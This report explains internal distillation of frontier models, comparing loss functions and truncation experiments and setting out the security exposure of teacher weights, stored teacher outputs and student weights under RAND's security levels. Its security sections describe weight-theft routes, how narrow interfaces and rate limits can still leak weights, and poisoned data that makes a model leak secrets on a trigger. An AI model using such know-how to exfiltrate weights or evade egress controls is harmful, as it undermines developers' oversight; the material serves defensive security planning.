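# Internal distillation of frontier models into smaller models, and its security exposure

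## What is internal distillation, and what does a developer have to protect when it distils?

Knowledge distillation means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The teacher is usually large and expensive to run, and the student is usually much smaller. In internal distillation, one company owns both models. It builds a very large teacher at great cost, runs it on huge numbers of questions or passages of text, and trains a small student to reproduce its outputs.

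Frontier AI developers (those whose models match or beat the best of their time) routinely distil their own flagship models, as the industry's association, the Frontier Model Forum, acknowledges in its *Issue Brief* (2026). The brief is mostly about outsiders who distil without permission, but internal distillation creates a security problem too. The flagship, which serves as the teacher, may be the most valuable file the company owns, and distillation means running it intensively, for a long time, for other teams and their software. It also produces a second file that is much easier to steal and has some of the teacher's abilities.

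### What the student learns from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives a ratio of about four tokens to every three words. Given some text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Its vocabulary may hold tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The model calculates the logits from the text using billions of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights file and the necessary computers can run the model.

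Logits can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose a toy model with a vocabulary of five tokens has just read "She poured the coffee into a", and the next word in the original text was "mug".

| Next token | Teacher's logit | *e* to that power | Teacher's probability | Target from the text alone |
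|---|---|---|---|---|
| mug | 4.0 | 54.6 | 51% | 100% |
| cup | 3.7 | 40.4 | 38% | 0% |
| glass | 2.0 | 7.4 | 7% | 0% |
| thermos | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4% | 0% |
| violin | −3.0 | 0.05 | 0.05% | 0% |

The last two columns give a student different training signals. In standard training, each step pushes every logit of the student up or down in proportion to the gap between the target probability and the student's own. Suppose an untrained student gives each of the five tokens 20%. Training on the text alone pushes "mug" up by 80 points and the other four down by 20 each, so "cup" is penalised as much as "violin" even though it would also fit the sentence. Training on the teacher's probabilities pushes "mug" up by 31 points and "cup" up by 18, and pushes "glass" down by 13, "thermos" by 16 and "violin" by 20. This single position therefore teaches the student that "mug" and "cup" are near-substitutes,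 that "glass" is possible, and that "violin" is implausible.

A student could eventually learn the same probabilities from enough plain text about coffee. But "violin" turns up only about once in 2,100 tries, so a student that sees only sampled words needs thousands of them to learn how unlikely it is. The full distribution gives that probability directly. Distillation methods differ in how much of the distribution they use, and some train only on text that the teacher has written. A developer that owns the teacher can also use more than the probabilities. The Frontier Model Forum notes that authorised distillation may use the teacher's hidden states, the internal vectors from which a model computes its logits, whereas outsiders often have only the outputs.

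### Why developers distil

Developers distil large models into smaller ones mostly because large models are expensive to serve. Each token of an answer requires a pass through the model, so a bigger model generally costs more to run and takes longer to answer. Google's Gemini models come in tiers, with Pro at the top and the faster, cheaper Flash beneath it. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) states that the models of "Flash size and below" use distillation, as the previous generation did.

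The same passage suggests how much Google values the teacher's probabilities. Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary would take too much space, so Google approximates the distribution with only *k* tokens at each position. Even that multiplies the storage and the flow of training data by *k*. Google says the gain in quality is worth it, because the result is good models that cost less to serve.

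The Frontier Model Forum lists further reasons to distil: faster responses, models tuned to one task or to a field such as the life sciences, and models small enough to run on the user's own device. A student model that runs on a customer's phone is stored there as a file, so security at the developer's data centre does little to protect it.

### What there is to steal or spoil

The first thing a developer has to protect is the teacher's weights. They are the product of everything that went into the model, including training costs that RAND reports as $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief who has the weights needs only the hardware to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights themselves. The developer can't monitor how the stolen model is used, and the thief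 can also remove its refusals. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites research showing that further training easily removes such safeguards from a stolen model. By early 2024, RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

The developer must also protect the transfer set, the stored teacher outputs on which the student trains. Rival companies evidently value such outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to improve their own models. Unlike those exchanges, an internal transfer set is already collected in one place, and it may also include the teacher's probabilities.

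The student's weights are the third asset. How closely a developer needs to guard them depends on what the student can do. RAND's analysis doesn't settle this, because it covers only models whose weights somebody has already judged critical to secure.

The developer also has to protect the integrity of all three. An attacker may prefer to alter a model or its training data rather than steal them. A change to the teacher or the transfer set could pass into the student, so distillation is a possible route for sabotage as well as theft. RAND's report covers only theft and copying and leaves integrity out of scope. Some of its measures also protect integrity, such as regularly comparing the software in use against a protected reference copy, but a system could meet RAND's standard for secrecy and still be open to tampering.

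### Who might try

RAND catalogues 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories. For distillation they come down to three kinds of attacker.

Outside intruders break in by exploiting software flaws, using stolen passwords or, occasionally, physically entering the building. They look for the least secure copy of the weights, so if a company guards its main store perfectly but a less secure duplicate exists elsewhere, they take the duplicate. A distillation team that loads the teacher onto its own cluster for convenience creates another copy to guard.

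Insiders already have access, and they may be disgruntled, bribed, blackmailed or planted as job candidates. An intruder who takes over an employee's laptop looks much like an insider to the developer. The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about many other things. Large models make the problem worse because many people have access to their weights, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* attributes to the many teams that collect data, pre-train and post-train a model. Distillation can add another team.

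Attackers can also get in through compromised software, without the help of a disloyal employee. Training code depends on many outside libraries, and an attacker who corrupts one can run code inside the company with whatever access the training job has. RAND cites a December 2022 attack on a component used by PyTorch, one of the most common libraries for training models. AI tools are a newer route. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study of how to protect research know-how, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that an internal coding assistant with broad access may show people material they aren't cleared to see, and that poisoned training data might make a deployed model leak secrets when an attacker triggers it.

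### Five levels of security

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to compare defences. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker that a system at that level can probably stop, and includes all the measures of the levels below it. The attackers' budgets are for a single operation.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
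| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with fewer resources and real access |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

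The scale summarises the judgement of about thirty specialists, gathered in interviews, and is less reliable at the higher levels. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. Even so, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the five attacker classes unchanged in July 2026 and built a parallel set of levels on them.

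The important step for internal distillation is from SL2 to SL3, because SL2 does not account for insiders. From SL3 upwards, the developer has to assume that a person with a valid login, or a program running under one, may be trying to copy the weights.

### Why the defence is a narrow interface

Most people who use a model need its answers but don't need to see its weights, so weights are easier to protect than, for example, a design document, which is useless to a colleague who cannot read it. At SL3, RAND therefore rules out direct read access to the weights, even for authorised staff, and offers three substitutes. Its reason is that anyone who can read the file can copy it.

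The first is a small set of functions that the security team has checked. For ordinary use, these take in text and return only tokens or logits. The second lets researchers run any code next to the weights, on a machine that strictly limits how much data comes back. The third is a sealed room where engineers work freely on an isolated network, and no storage device enters or leaves.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives much the same advice in more general terms. It recommends that staff have access only while they need it, and that applications use the model through a "narrow API" (an API is the set of requests that one program may make of another) that is hardened against break-ins and monitored for signs of theft.

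A narrow interface is hard to design because a function that returns very little per call can still leak the whole model. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight on request, which a caller can run in a loop until they have every weight. An engineer can also recover the weights from a function that runs the model with any training objective the caller supplies and returns only the loss, if they choose the objectives cleverly. Much existing research software, including popular tools for debugging models, fails RAND's test because it needs the full weights.

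Limiting the rate of output is a second safeguard in case the first one fails, and it does not depend on guessing the attacker's method. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models write, argues that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody has stolen more than 10 GB. This limit is useful because frontier models are so large. RAND suggests that a researcher might receive 1 GB of output a month, and at that rate a model of 1 TB (1,000 GB) would take 83 years to leave. A thief could need less time, however, by copying the weights at reduced precision or taking only part of the model, and RAND advises developers to assume that the useful portion is at least ten times smaller than the file. RAND's example allowance is also too loose for the cap it proposes on total output, which is, for example, 1% of the weights a year. Fifty accounts with 1 GB a month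 each could move 600 GB a year, more than half of that 1 TB model.

At SL4 the limit covers every connection and is enforced in hardware, for instance with cables that cannot carry more than the limit allows. A draft standard for SL5 names the two parts of this arrangement. The weight enclave is the isolated zone that holds the weights and everything that must access them, and the egress cap is the hard limit on what leaves the enclave.

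The value of such limits was among the most heated disputes in RAND's interviews. Some experts thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work. Even a narrow interface doesn't fully protect a model. Google DeepMind warns in its paper that an outsider with ordinary API access can gradually recover approximate weights or details of the architecture, and that distillation through the API may let a bad actor recreate a model without access to its weights.

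Rate limits are hard to apply to internal distillation, which is legitimate work that needs a great deal of output from the teacher, often in the more detailed form of probabilities. A limit tight enough to stop a thief may also leave the student with too little training data. Rate limits also protect the student poorly because it is small. With 8 billion weights at 4 bits each, it would take up 4 GB, and a thief could take it out in four months within a single researcher's monthly quota. RAND warned that rate-limiting "may cease to be tenable" if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

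A developer that distils therefore has to determine whether the teacher's weights can stay behind an interface that returns only text or probabilities while the student learns what it needs. It also has to determine whether the student inherits enough of the teacher's capability to need the same protection.

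## What does each distillation method need from the teacher, and what is lost when it gets less?

Some distillation methods need only text the teacher generates, while others need a copy of its layers. Most need something in between, the teacher's output probabilities. How much of the teacher a developer can keep behind an interface depends on the method. Methods that need less from the teacher lose something, and researchers who have tried to measure the loss have reached conflicting results.

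### Training on the teacher's text

In the simplest method, the teacher answers a large set of prompts and the student trains on the answers as it would on any other text. If *y* is the token the teacher wrote at some position, and *q*(*y*) is the probability the student gives to that token, the loss at that position is

loss = −log *q*(*y*)

The loss is zero when the student is certain of *y*, and it grows without limit as *q*(*y*) approaches zero. Training sums the loss over every position and adjusts the student to reduce the total. The method requires only a sampling interface, a service that takes a prompt and returns generated text. Ordinary customers have this access.

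The student learns slowly about the alternatives to each token. It also trains only on text the teacher wrote, but when used, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) presents on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the training text, as a remedy for this mismatch.

### Matching stored probabilities

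A developer can also store the teacher's probabilities alongside the text and train the student to match them. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If *p*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v* and *q*(*v*) is the student's, then

KL(*p*‖*q*) = sum over all tokens *v* of *p*(*v*) × log(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. In the earlier coffee example, where the untrained student gives each of the five tokens 20%, it is 0.58 nats.

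Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who set out the classical form of the method in 2015, added a temperature, τ. Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, a study from NVIDIA, write the loss as

loss = τ² × KL(*p*<sub>τ</sub>‖*q*<sub>τ</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>τ</sub> and *q*<sub>τ</sub> are the softmax probabilities after dividing every logit by τ. A temperature of 2 lowers the teacher's probability for "mug" from 51% to 39% and raises its probability for "violin" from 0.05% to 1.2%, so unlikely tokens count for more in the loss. The factor τ² makes up for the weaker gradients that flatter distributions produce. Ghita and Desai leave τ at 1, which gives the plain KL divergence.

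*Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025), a Samsung study, estimates that storing the teacher's probability for every token in Llama 3's vocabulary, at each position in a trillion tokens of training text, would take 128 petabytes. Most developers therefore store only the probabilities of the *k* most probable tokens at each position, called the top *k*, and must then decide how to handle the discarded probability.

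That decision changes what the student learns. Suppose the teacher in the coffee example passes on only its top two tokens, "mug" and "cup", which together hold 89% of its probability. The table shows the push one training step gives each of the untrained student's logits, in percentage points.

| Next token | All five probabilities | Top 2, renormalised | Top 2, student's full softmax | Top 2 plus one remainder |
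|---|---|---|---|---|
| mug | +31 | +7 | +33 | +31 |
| cup | +18 | −7 | +20 | +18 |
| glass | −13 | 0 | −18 | −16 |
| thermos | −16 | 0 | −18 | −16 |
| violin | −20 | 0 | −18 | −16 |

Renormalising rescales both models' probabilities so that the kept tokens add up to 100%. The teacher then has 57% on "mug" and 43% on "cup", and the student has 50% on each. Training pushes "cup" down, even though the student originally gave it 20% and the teacher 38%, and applies no push to the other three tokens.

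The developer can instead leave the student's probabilities over the whole vocabulary as they are and compare only the kept tokens. Training then lowers the probability of every discarded token, pushing "glass" down as hard as "violin". *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) derives that a student trained this way ends up giving each kept token its renormalised probability and every other token zero.

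Storing one more number, the total of the discarded probabilities, corrects much of this. Anshumann and colleagues call the extra entry a "ghost token". The pushes on "mug" and "cup" are now exactly right, and so is the total push on the rest, but the target still doesn't distinguish "glass" from "violin".

Ghita and Desai give an identity that accounts for all of these cases. Let *M* be the teacher's total probability on the kept tokens. Then

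KL(*p*‖*q*) = *M* × KL(kept) + (1 − *M*) × KL(discarded) + KL(totals)

KL(kept) compares the two models' relative probabilities among the kept tokens, and KL(discarded) does the same among the discarded tokens. KL(totals) compares the total probability each model puts on the kept tokens. The renormalised loss consists of KL(kept) alone. A ghost token adds KL(totals), but computing KL(discarded) requires information about individual discarded tokens.

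Anshumann and colleagues found a way to supply it with little overhead. They draw tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities, instead of keeping the most probable ones, and store how often each token comes up. A token like "violin" seldom appears in the tally, but over many positions it appears as often as the teacher's probabilities imply, so the target is right on average. Because the tally contains only counts of sampled tokens, someone could in principle build it through an interface that returns only sampled tokens, by generating the next token repeatedly at the same position.

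### Scoring the student's own text

On-policy distillation reverses the roles. The student writes the text and the teacher scores it, so the student trains on the situations it gets itself into. The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, which weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's:

KL(*q*‖*p*) = sum over all tokens *v* of *q*(*v*) × log(*q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*))

For the untrained student in the coffee example, this comes to 1.42 nats, compared with 0.58 in the forward direction. "Violin" alone contributes 1.21 of the 1.42, because the student gives it a 20% probability and the teacher gives it almost none.

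The reverse divergence is an average over the student's own choices, so a developer can estimate it from the one token the student actually wrote. For that token *y*, the training job computes a reward

*r* = log *p*(*y*) − log *q*(*y*)

and raises or lowers the student's log-probability for *y* in proportion to *r*. (A log-probability is simply the logarithm of a token's probability.) The student's half of the formula is already at hand, so the teacher has to supply one number per token. It can do so through a scoring interface, a service that takes a text and returns the teacher's log-probabilities for its tokens, or for the top *k* at each position. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) describes this single-number version as the one that earlier work on on-policy distillation uses most.

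It is also noisy. The reward is +0.94 if the untrained student writes "mug" and −6.06 if it writes "violin". Over many draws the rewards average −1.42, the negative of the reverse divergence, but the reward at any single step may be far from that.

Getting more probabilities from the teacher at each position reduces the noise. These can cover the whole vocabulary or a short list of tokens, often the *k* that the student rates most likely. If the list comes from the student, the service has to return probabilities for tokens that the caller names, which requires a somewhat wider interface than returning the teacher's own top *k*. In all these versions the text changes as the student learns, so the teacher normally has to stay available throughout training.

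### Hidden states and pruned weights

A model computes its logits by multiplying its hidden state at each position by its last weight matrix, the output head. A developer can distill from the teacher's hidden states in two very different ways.

The teacher's side can store the full distribution compactly by saving the final hidden state, which the training job multiplies by a copy of the output head to recover every logit. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a system that works this way. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) compared the loss from stored hidden states with the loss from a live teacher and found no difference at any of 200 training steps. The security drawback is that the training job holds a copy of the output head, which is part of the teacher's weights.

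Memory-saving software can have the same effect. The routine in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) computes the exact full-vocabulary divergence without storing a complete set of logits, by doing the last multiplication for one block of the vocabulary at a time. The machine that does this multiplication for the teacher must hold the teacher's output head.

The other use, feature matching, trains the student's hidden states to resemble the teacher's. A typical loss is the squared distance between them,

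loss = ‖*A* *h*<sub>student</sub> − *h*<sub>teacher</sub>‖²

where *A* is a matrix that converts between the two models' vector sizes. This needs no teacher weights, but it doesn't work alone. When Khanbayov and Kurban tried it on Qwen3-1.7B (from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 family) and a 0.6-billion-weight student, the training loss fell steadily and the student ended with a perplexity of 83,248. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the average loss on a text, and the same student reached 18.6 when it trained on the full distribution.

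*Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the same collapse in a different student. After training on hidden states alone, it scored about 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 59.9% when trained to match probabilities and 60.6% with both losses. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the scores were about 4%, 65.9% and 67.5%. In this experiment, a developer that refused to export hidden states for feature matching would therefore have lost less than two points on either test.

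The most demanding method starts with a student made from parts of the teacher. Ryskulov and colleagues describe NVIDIA's Minitron work, in which developers prune a large model into a smaller one and then use distillation to repair the damage. Pruning deletes parts of the network, so it requires the weights. The repair can use any of the losses above. A developer could prune inside the weight enclave and export only the smaller model, but that file would consist of the teacher's remaining weights.

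| What the training job receives | Method | Loss | Teacher weights in the training job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | Training on text | −log *q*(*y*) | No |
| One log-probability per token | On-policy, single-token estimate | Estimated KL(*q*‖*p*) | No |
| *k* probabilities per token | Stored or on-policy top-*k* | KL over *k* tokens | No |
| Every probability | Stored or on-policy, full vocabulary | KL over the vocabulary | No |
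| Hidden states | Feature matching | Squared distance | No |
| Final hidden states and the output head | Rebuilding the logits | KL over the vocabulary | Yes, the output head |
| A pruned copy of the teacher | Minitron-style repair | Any of the above | Yes, the parts that survive pruning |

A "no" in the last column means the method can run without the teacher's weights, though a developer may still load the whole teacher next to the student for convenience.

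### What a renormalised loss leaves out

Khanbayov and Kurban disprove the assumption that rescaling truncated probabilities makes up for whatever is missing, an assumption behind the common practice of renormalising them. In their example, the vocabulary has twelve tokens and the teacher passes on the top four.

| | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 40% | 40% | 20% |
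| Next | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Next | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Next | 8% | 8% | 4% |
| The other eight tokens together | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Top four after renormalising | 50, 25, 15, 10 | 50, 25, 15, 10 | 50, 25, 15, 10 |
| Renormalised loss | | 0 | 0 |
| Full KL divergence from the teacher | | 0 | 0.335 nats |

Student A is a perfect copy of the teacher. To get student B, subtract log 6 (about 1.79) from each of A's top four logits. This divides each of those tokens' weights by six, so the four keep the same proportions to one another while their combined weight falls from 0.80 to 0.133. The other eight still weigh 0.20. After rescaling to 100%, the top four have 40% of the probability and the other eight have 60%, compared with only 20% in the teacher. The full divergence is 0.80 × log(0.80/0.40) + 0.20 × log(0.20/0.60), or 0.335 nats, but the renormalised loss is zero because the proportions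 among the top four haven't changed.

The theorem shows that, in general, adding the same constant to every kept logit leaves the renormalised loss unchanged, so the gradient in that direction is exactly zero. Khanbayov and Kurban checked this with Qwen3-8B teaching Qwen3-0.6B and found a gradient of two or three parts in 10¹⁵, which is rounding error. They also show that the gradient of the full loss equals the gradient of the truncated loss plus a term that depends on the discarded probabilities. Training on the truncated loss omits that term.

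A zero gradient means that training doesn't directly correct the probability the student puts outside the top *k*. That probability won't necessarily drift, because every position shares the same weights and a correction at one position can help or hurt at another. In an experiment with *k* set to 256, Llama 3.1 8B taught a one-billion-weight Llama. The teacher left 2.2% of its probability outside the top 256 on average, and the student began at 5.0%. After 500 steps of renormalised training, the student's figure had risen to 7.8%, while that of a student trained on the full vocabulary had fallen slightly to 4.7%. Much of the extra probability had gone to common word beginnings such as "re", "pre" and "un", which often fall just outside the cutoff.

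Many developers add the ordinary text loss, −log *q*(*y*), to the distillation loss. When Khanbayov and Kurban did so, the truncated student finished at 5.4% instead of 7.8%. The text loss constrained the probabilities the student gave to unlikely tokens, and nothing else does this in a recipe that omits it.

The damage was much larger in an on-policy experiment in which Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-0.6B on text the student wrote, with forward KL divergence as the only loss. Khanbayov and Kurban measured the full divergence between student and teacher on held-out text, splitting the positions at the median of the teacher's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Where the teacher was fairly sure of the next token, the divergence was 0.45 nats after training on the top 100 tokens and 0.42 after training on the full vocabulary. Where the teacher was unsure, it was 4.03 nats with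 the top 100 and 0.59 with the full vocabulary.

In stored-text training, by contrast, the choice of *k* mattered less than the size of the student. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher and *k* at 64, the held-out divergence was 0.83 nats for a 0.6-billion-weight student and 0.43 for a 1.7-billion-weight one. Raising *k* sixteenfold, to 1,024, lowered the smaller student's divergence only to 0.73.

### Why the experiments on stored probabilities disagree

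Ghita and Desai reached almost the opposite conclusion. They had Qwen3-4B teach Qwen3-1.7B on about 536,000 examples with reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its final answer), then repeated the training with smaller and smaller shares of the 151,936-token vocabulary. At 0.01%, or 15 tokens, the student scored 47.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam of about 12,000 questions, compared with 47.4% with the full vocabulary. Scores at every setting in between were within about a third of a point of the full-vocabulary score. A larger pair, Qwen3-8B teaching Qwen3-4B, also showed no loss at 15 tokens.

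Anshumann and colleagues, however, found that a small *k* can be worse than having no teacher. They trained 300-million-weight students from scratch with a 3-billion-weight teacher. Training on plain text gave a loss of 2.81, and training on the teacher's full distribution gave 2.75. Keeping only the teacher's top 12 tokens gave 2.87. Students needed about 50 tokens to do better than with plain text, and 300 tokens gave a loss of 2.76. Students with small *k* were also overconfident. The gap between their confidence and accuracy averaged 4.7 percentage points with 12 tokens, compared with 0.7 with the full distribution. Random sampling with an average of 12 distinct tokens matched the full distribution's loss of 2.75.

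The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Ghita and Desai let the student pick its most probable token at every step, so a benchmark score changes only if that token changes, however wrong the other probabilities are. They also measured the full KL divergence, which did get worse at the smallest settings. Loss and benchmark scores also disagreed in a larger experiment by Anshumann and colleagues, in which Llama 3 8B taught a 3-billion-weight student. The top-12 version had a worse loss than the version trained on plain text (2.50 against 2.37) but scored higher on a set of standard benchmarks (56.6 against 55.6).

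The students also had different starting points. Samsung's student began with random weights and had to learn every probability from the target. NVIDIA's was a finished model that already had sensible probabilities for unlikely tokens, which the renormalised loss does not directly adjust. Every distilled version of it scored below the original Qwen3-1.7B on MMLU-Pro. Ghita and Desai attribute this to the training data and point out that the full-vocabulary student declined too. But because the training did not improve the score, it is a weak test of how much the student would have learned from the missing probabilities.

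Qwen3 may also be an easy case. On NVIDIA's reasoning traces, the top 15 tokens held at least 90% of Qwen3-4B's probability at 99% of positions. Khanbayov and Kurban compared teachers on the same kind of general text and found that an average of 2.8% of Qwen3-4B's probability fell outside its top 64 tokens, compared with 15.1% for Google's Gemma-3-4B. In their stored-text runs, training on the full vocabulary clearly beat training on the top 1,024 tokens for Gemma but did slightly worse for two Qwen3 pairs. They tested only five teachers, and the severe on-policy result above also came from Qwen3, so having most of the teacher's probability in a few tokens doesn't guarantee that a student can learn well from those tokens alone.

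Truncation can also remove a rare token that the output depends on. Qwen3 marks the beginning and end of its reasoning with special tokens, and in early runs at NVIDIA, students trained on truncated probabilities often failed to close their reasoning. Ghita and Desai added both markers back by hand wherever the top *k* had left them out. They also tested a 12-billion-weight teacher and a 9-billion-weight student from NVIDIA's own Nemotron family. The student kept its score with 131 tokens, or 0.1% of the vocabulary, but with 26 or 13 tokens it never produced the closing marker, and they couldn't grade its answers. Khanbayov and Kurban cite a similar case from Shen and colleagues, who studied models that call software tools. The top 32 tokens held 99.99% of the teacher's probability but included the token that decided the call in only 0.4% of the prompts they checked. The share of probability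 retained is therefore a poor guide to whether a student will work.

Some of the disagreement remains unexplained. Ryskulov and colleagues report that training on a stored top 100 followed almost the same loss curve as training with a live teacher, though Khanbayov and Kurban object that matching a training loss is a weaker result than matching the quality of full-vocabulary training. Ghita and Desai cite the Minitron work's finding that small values of *k* harmed pruned students. Before testing, Khanbayov and Kurban wrote down a prediction that truncation hurts most when the teacher ranks its unlikely tokens consistently, but it failed when they tested it in three settings. Keeping more tokens helped in all three, but going beyond 1,024 improved the divergence by less than 1%.

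### How far one number per token goes

The least a teacher can supply for on-policy distillation is one log-probability per token, but *DeepSeek-V4* reports that these single-token estimates make the gradient vary widely and often make training unstable. DeepSeek therefore uses the full vocabulary when it merges more than ten specialised teachers into one student. *Influence-Directed Distillation* (2026) adds that the noisy signal can make a student's answers less varied.

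In *Look Before You Select*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the noise by comparing the direction of each method's gradient with that of the full-vocabulary gradient on the same batches of text. On their scale, 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The single-token estimate scored 0.29, and a list of the student's top 20 tokens scored 0.90. The single-token gradient was also more than five times too large.

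The effect on the finished students was smaller than those figures suggest. The table gives average accuracy in percent. It includes results from *Unbiased Top-k Estimation for On-Policy Distillation* (Meng, Gan and colleagues, 2026), which used the student's top 16 tokens.

| Study and task | Student | Before training | One token | Student's top *k* | Full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues, maths | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 22.9 | 27.2 | 31.9 | 32.9 |
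| Miao and colleagues, maths | Qwen3-4B-Base | 31.3 | 39.7 | 41.3 | 41.6 |
| Miao and colleagues, chemistry | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.9 | 31.5 | 34.9 | 37.0 |
| Miao and colleagues, chemistry | Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0 | 34.7 | 34.3 | 36.5 |
| Meng and colleagues, maths | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 17.7 | 24.2 | 24.8 | not run |
| Meng and colleagues, maths | Qwen3-4B-Base | 21.8 | 40.7 | 40.7 | not run |

In Miao and colleagues' maths test, the 4-billion-weight student improved about four fifths as much with one number per token as it did with the full vocabulary. The smaller student improved less than half as much. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), in which a model acts as its own teacher, reports results two to three points better with the full vocabulary.

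The studies' results conflict on whether a short list helps. It raised the maths score of Miao and colleagues' smaller student by almost five points but made almost no difference to either of Meng and colleagues' students. Miao and colleagues' teacher was a finished model of the same size as the student, while Meng and colleagues used an 8-billion-weight model with extra training in maths. Neither study varied only the teacher, so the cause of the difference in results is uncertain.

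Using the same log-probabilities better can close much of the gap. Meng and colleagues stopped renormalising the short list and used the token the student wrote to represent all tokens outside it. This makes the gradient correct on average and needs at most 17 log-probabilities per position. Accuracy rose from 40.7% to 45.1% for the larger student and from 24.8% to 28.9% for the smaller one.

*KL for a KL* (Oh, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses the noise more directly. It keeps the single-token estimate but subtracts the average reward at that position, which is the negative reverse KL divergence. In the coffee example the average is −1.42, so the reward for "violin" goes from −6.06 to −4.64 and the reward for "mug" goes from +0.94 to +2.36. The amount subtracted is the same whichever token the student writes, so the gradient is unchanged on average, and it varies less from one draw to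 the next. Across seven pairs of models, this method matched full-vocabulary training and took up to 57.7% less time.

Computing the average exactly would again require the full distribution, but Oh and colleagues found that approximating it from the student's top five tokens worked about as well. Noise in the single-token estimate therefore isn't enough by itself to justify exporting every logit. Their main experiments used students of 1.7 billion weights, far smaller than DeepSeek's, so they don't show that DeepSeek could have managed with less.

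All of these results depend on the teacher scoring new text as the student changes. A developer might prefer to run the teacher once, store its scores and disconnect it. A method called Lightning OPD does this by storing one log-probability per token on a fixed set of texts. Earlier work found that it did as well as live scoring in maths and programming. In *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it on tasks that require searching for information over several steps, using a 4-billion-weight student already trained on its teacher's text. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, Lightning OPD lowered the student's average score from 45.2 to 42.1, while live scoring raised it to 48.4.

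They argue that live scoring draws different tokens at the same kind of position over time, so it gradually covers the whole distribution. A fixed text contains only one token at each position, and a stored score for that token doesn't show how to divide the remaining probability. In the coffee example, a student could match the teacher's 51% for "mug" and still give the other 49% to "violin". Sun and colleagues fixed this by storing a set of likely tokens at selected positions, plus one number for the remainder, and the score rose to 49.5. On tasks like these, a developer has to export more information about each token if it disconnects the teacher before training begins than if it leaves the teacher running behind a scoring interface.

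## How do published pipelines connect the teacher to the student's training?

The simplest way to keep the teacher's weights away from the student's training is to run the teacher first and save its outputs, as Google does for its smaller Gemini models. In this kind of pipeline, one job loads the teacher, runs it over the training text and writes a short list of tokens and probabilities to disk for each position. A second job trains the student from those files. It needs no access to the teacher, so the developer can shut the teacher down first.

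Security then depends on guarding the files. *Gemini 2.5* describes training on pods of 8,960 chips spread over several data centres, and a student trained across sites needs its transfer set readable at each of them. The files also have to stay available for the whole run, because engineers sometimes go back and repeat steps. These replays and rollbacks made up about 4.5% of the steps Google computed. Google doesn't disclose how many tokens it keeps per position, where the teacher ran or who could read the stored probabilities.

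On-policy distillation needs a different design, because the teacher usually has to stay available throughout training. The phone maker Xiaomi and the AI companies DeepSeek and Reflection all use it, though for a different purpose from Google's. Each company trains specialist models, for example in mathematics or programming, and then uses them as teachers to combine their abilities in one student. These systems are good evidence about how to connect a teacher to the student's training, but because the teachers are often about as large as the student, they are weaker evidence about how much a small student can learn through each kind of connection.

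### A teacher that only returns scores

Xiaomi runs each teacher as a service outside the training system. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe a loop that repeats throughout training:

1. The training system draws a batch of prompts from several subjects.
2. The student writes an answer to each prompt, and the system records the student's own probabilities.
3. As soon as an answer is complete, the system sends it to the teacher for that subject.
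4. The teacher's service returns one log-probability per token, or the teacher's top *k* at each position.
5. The system updates the student.

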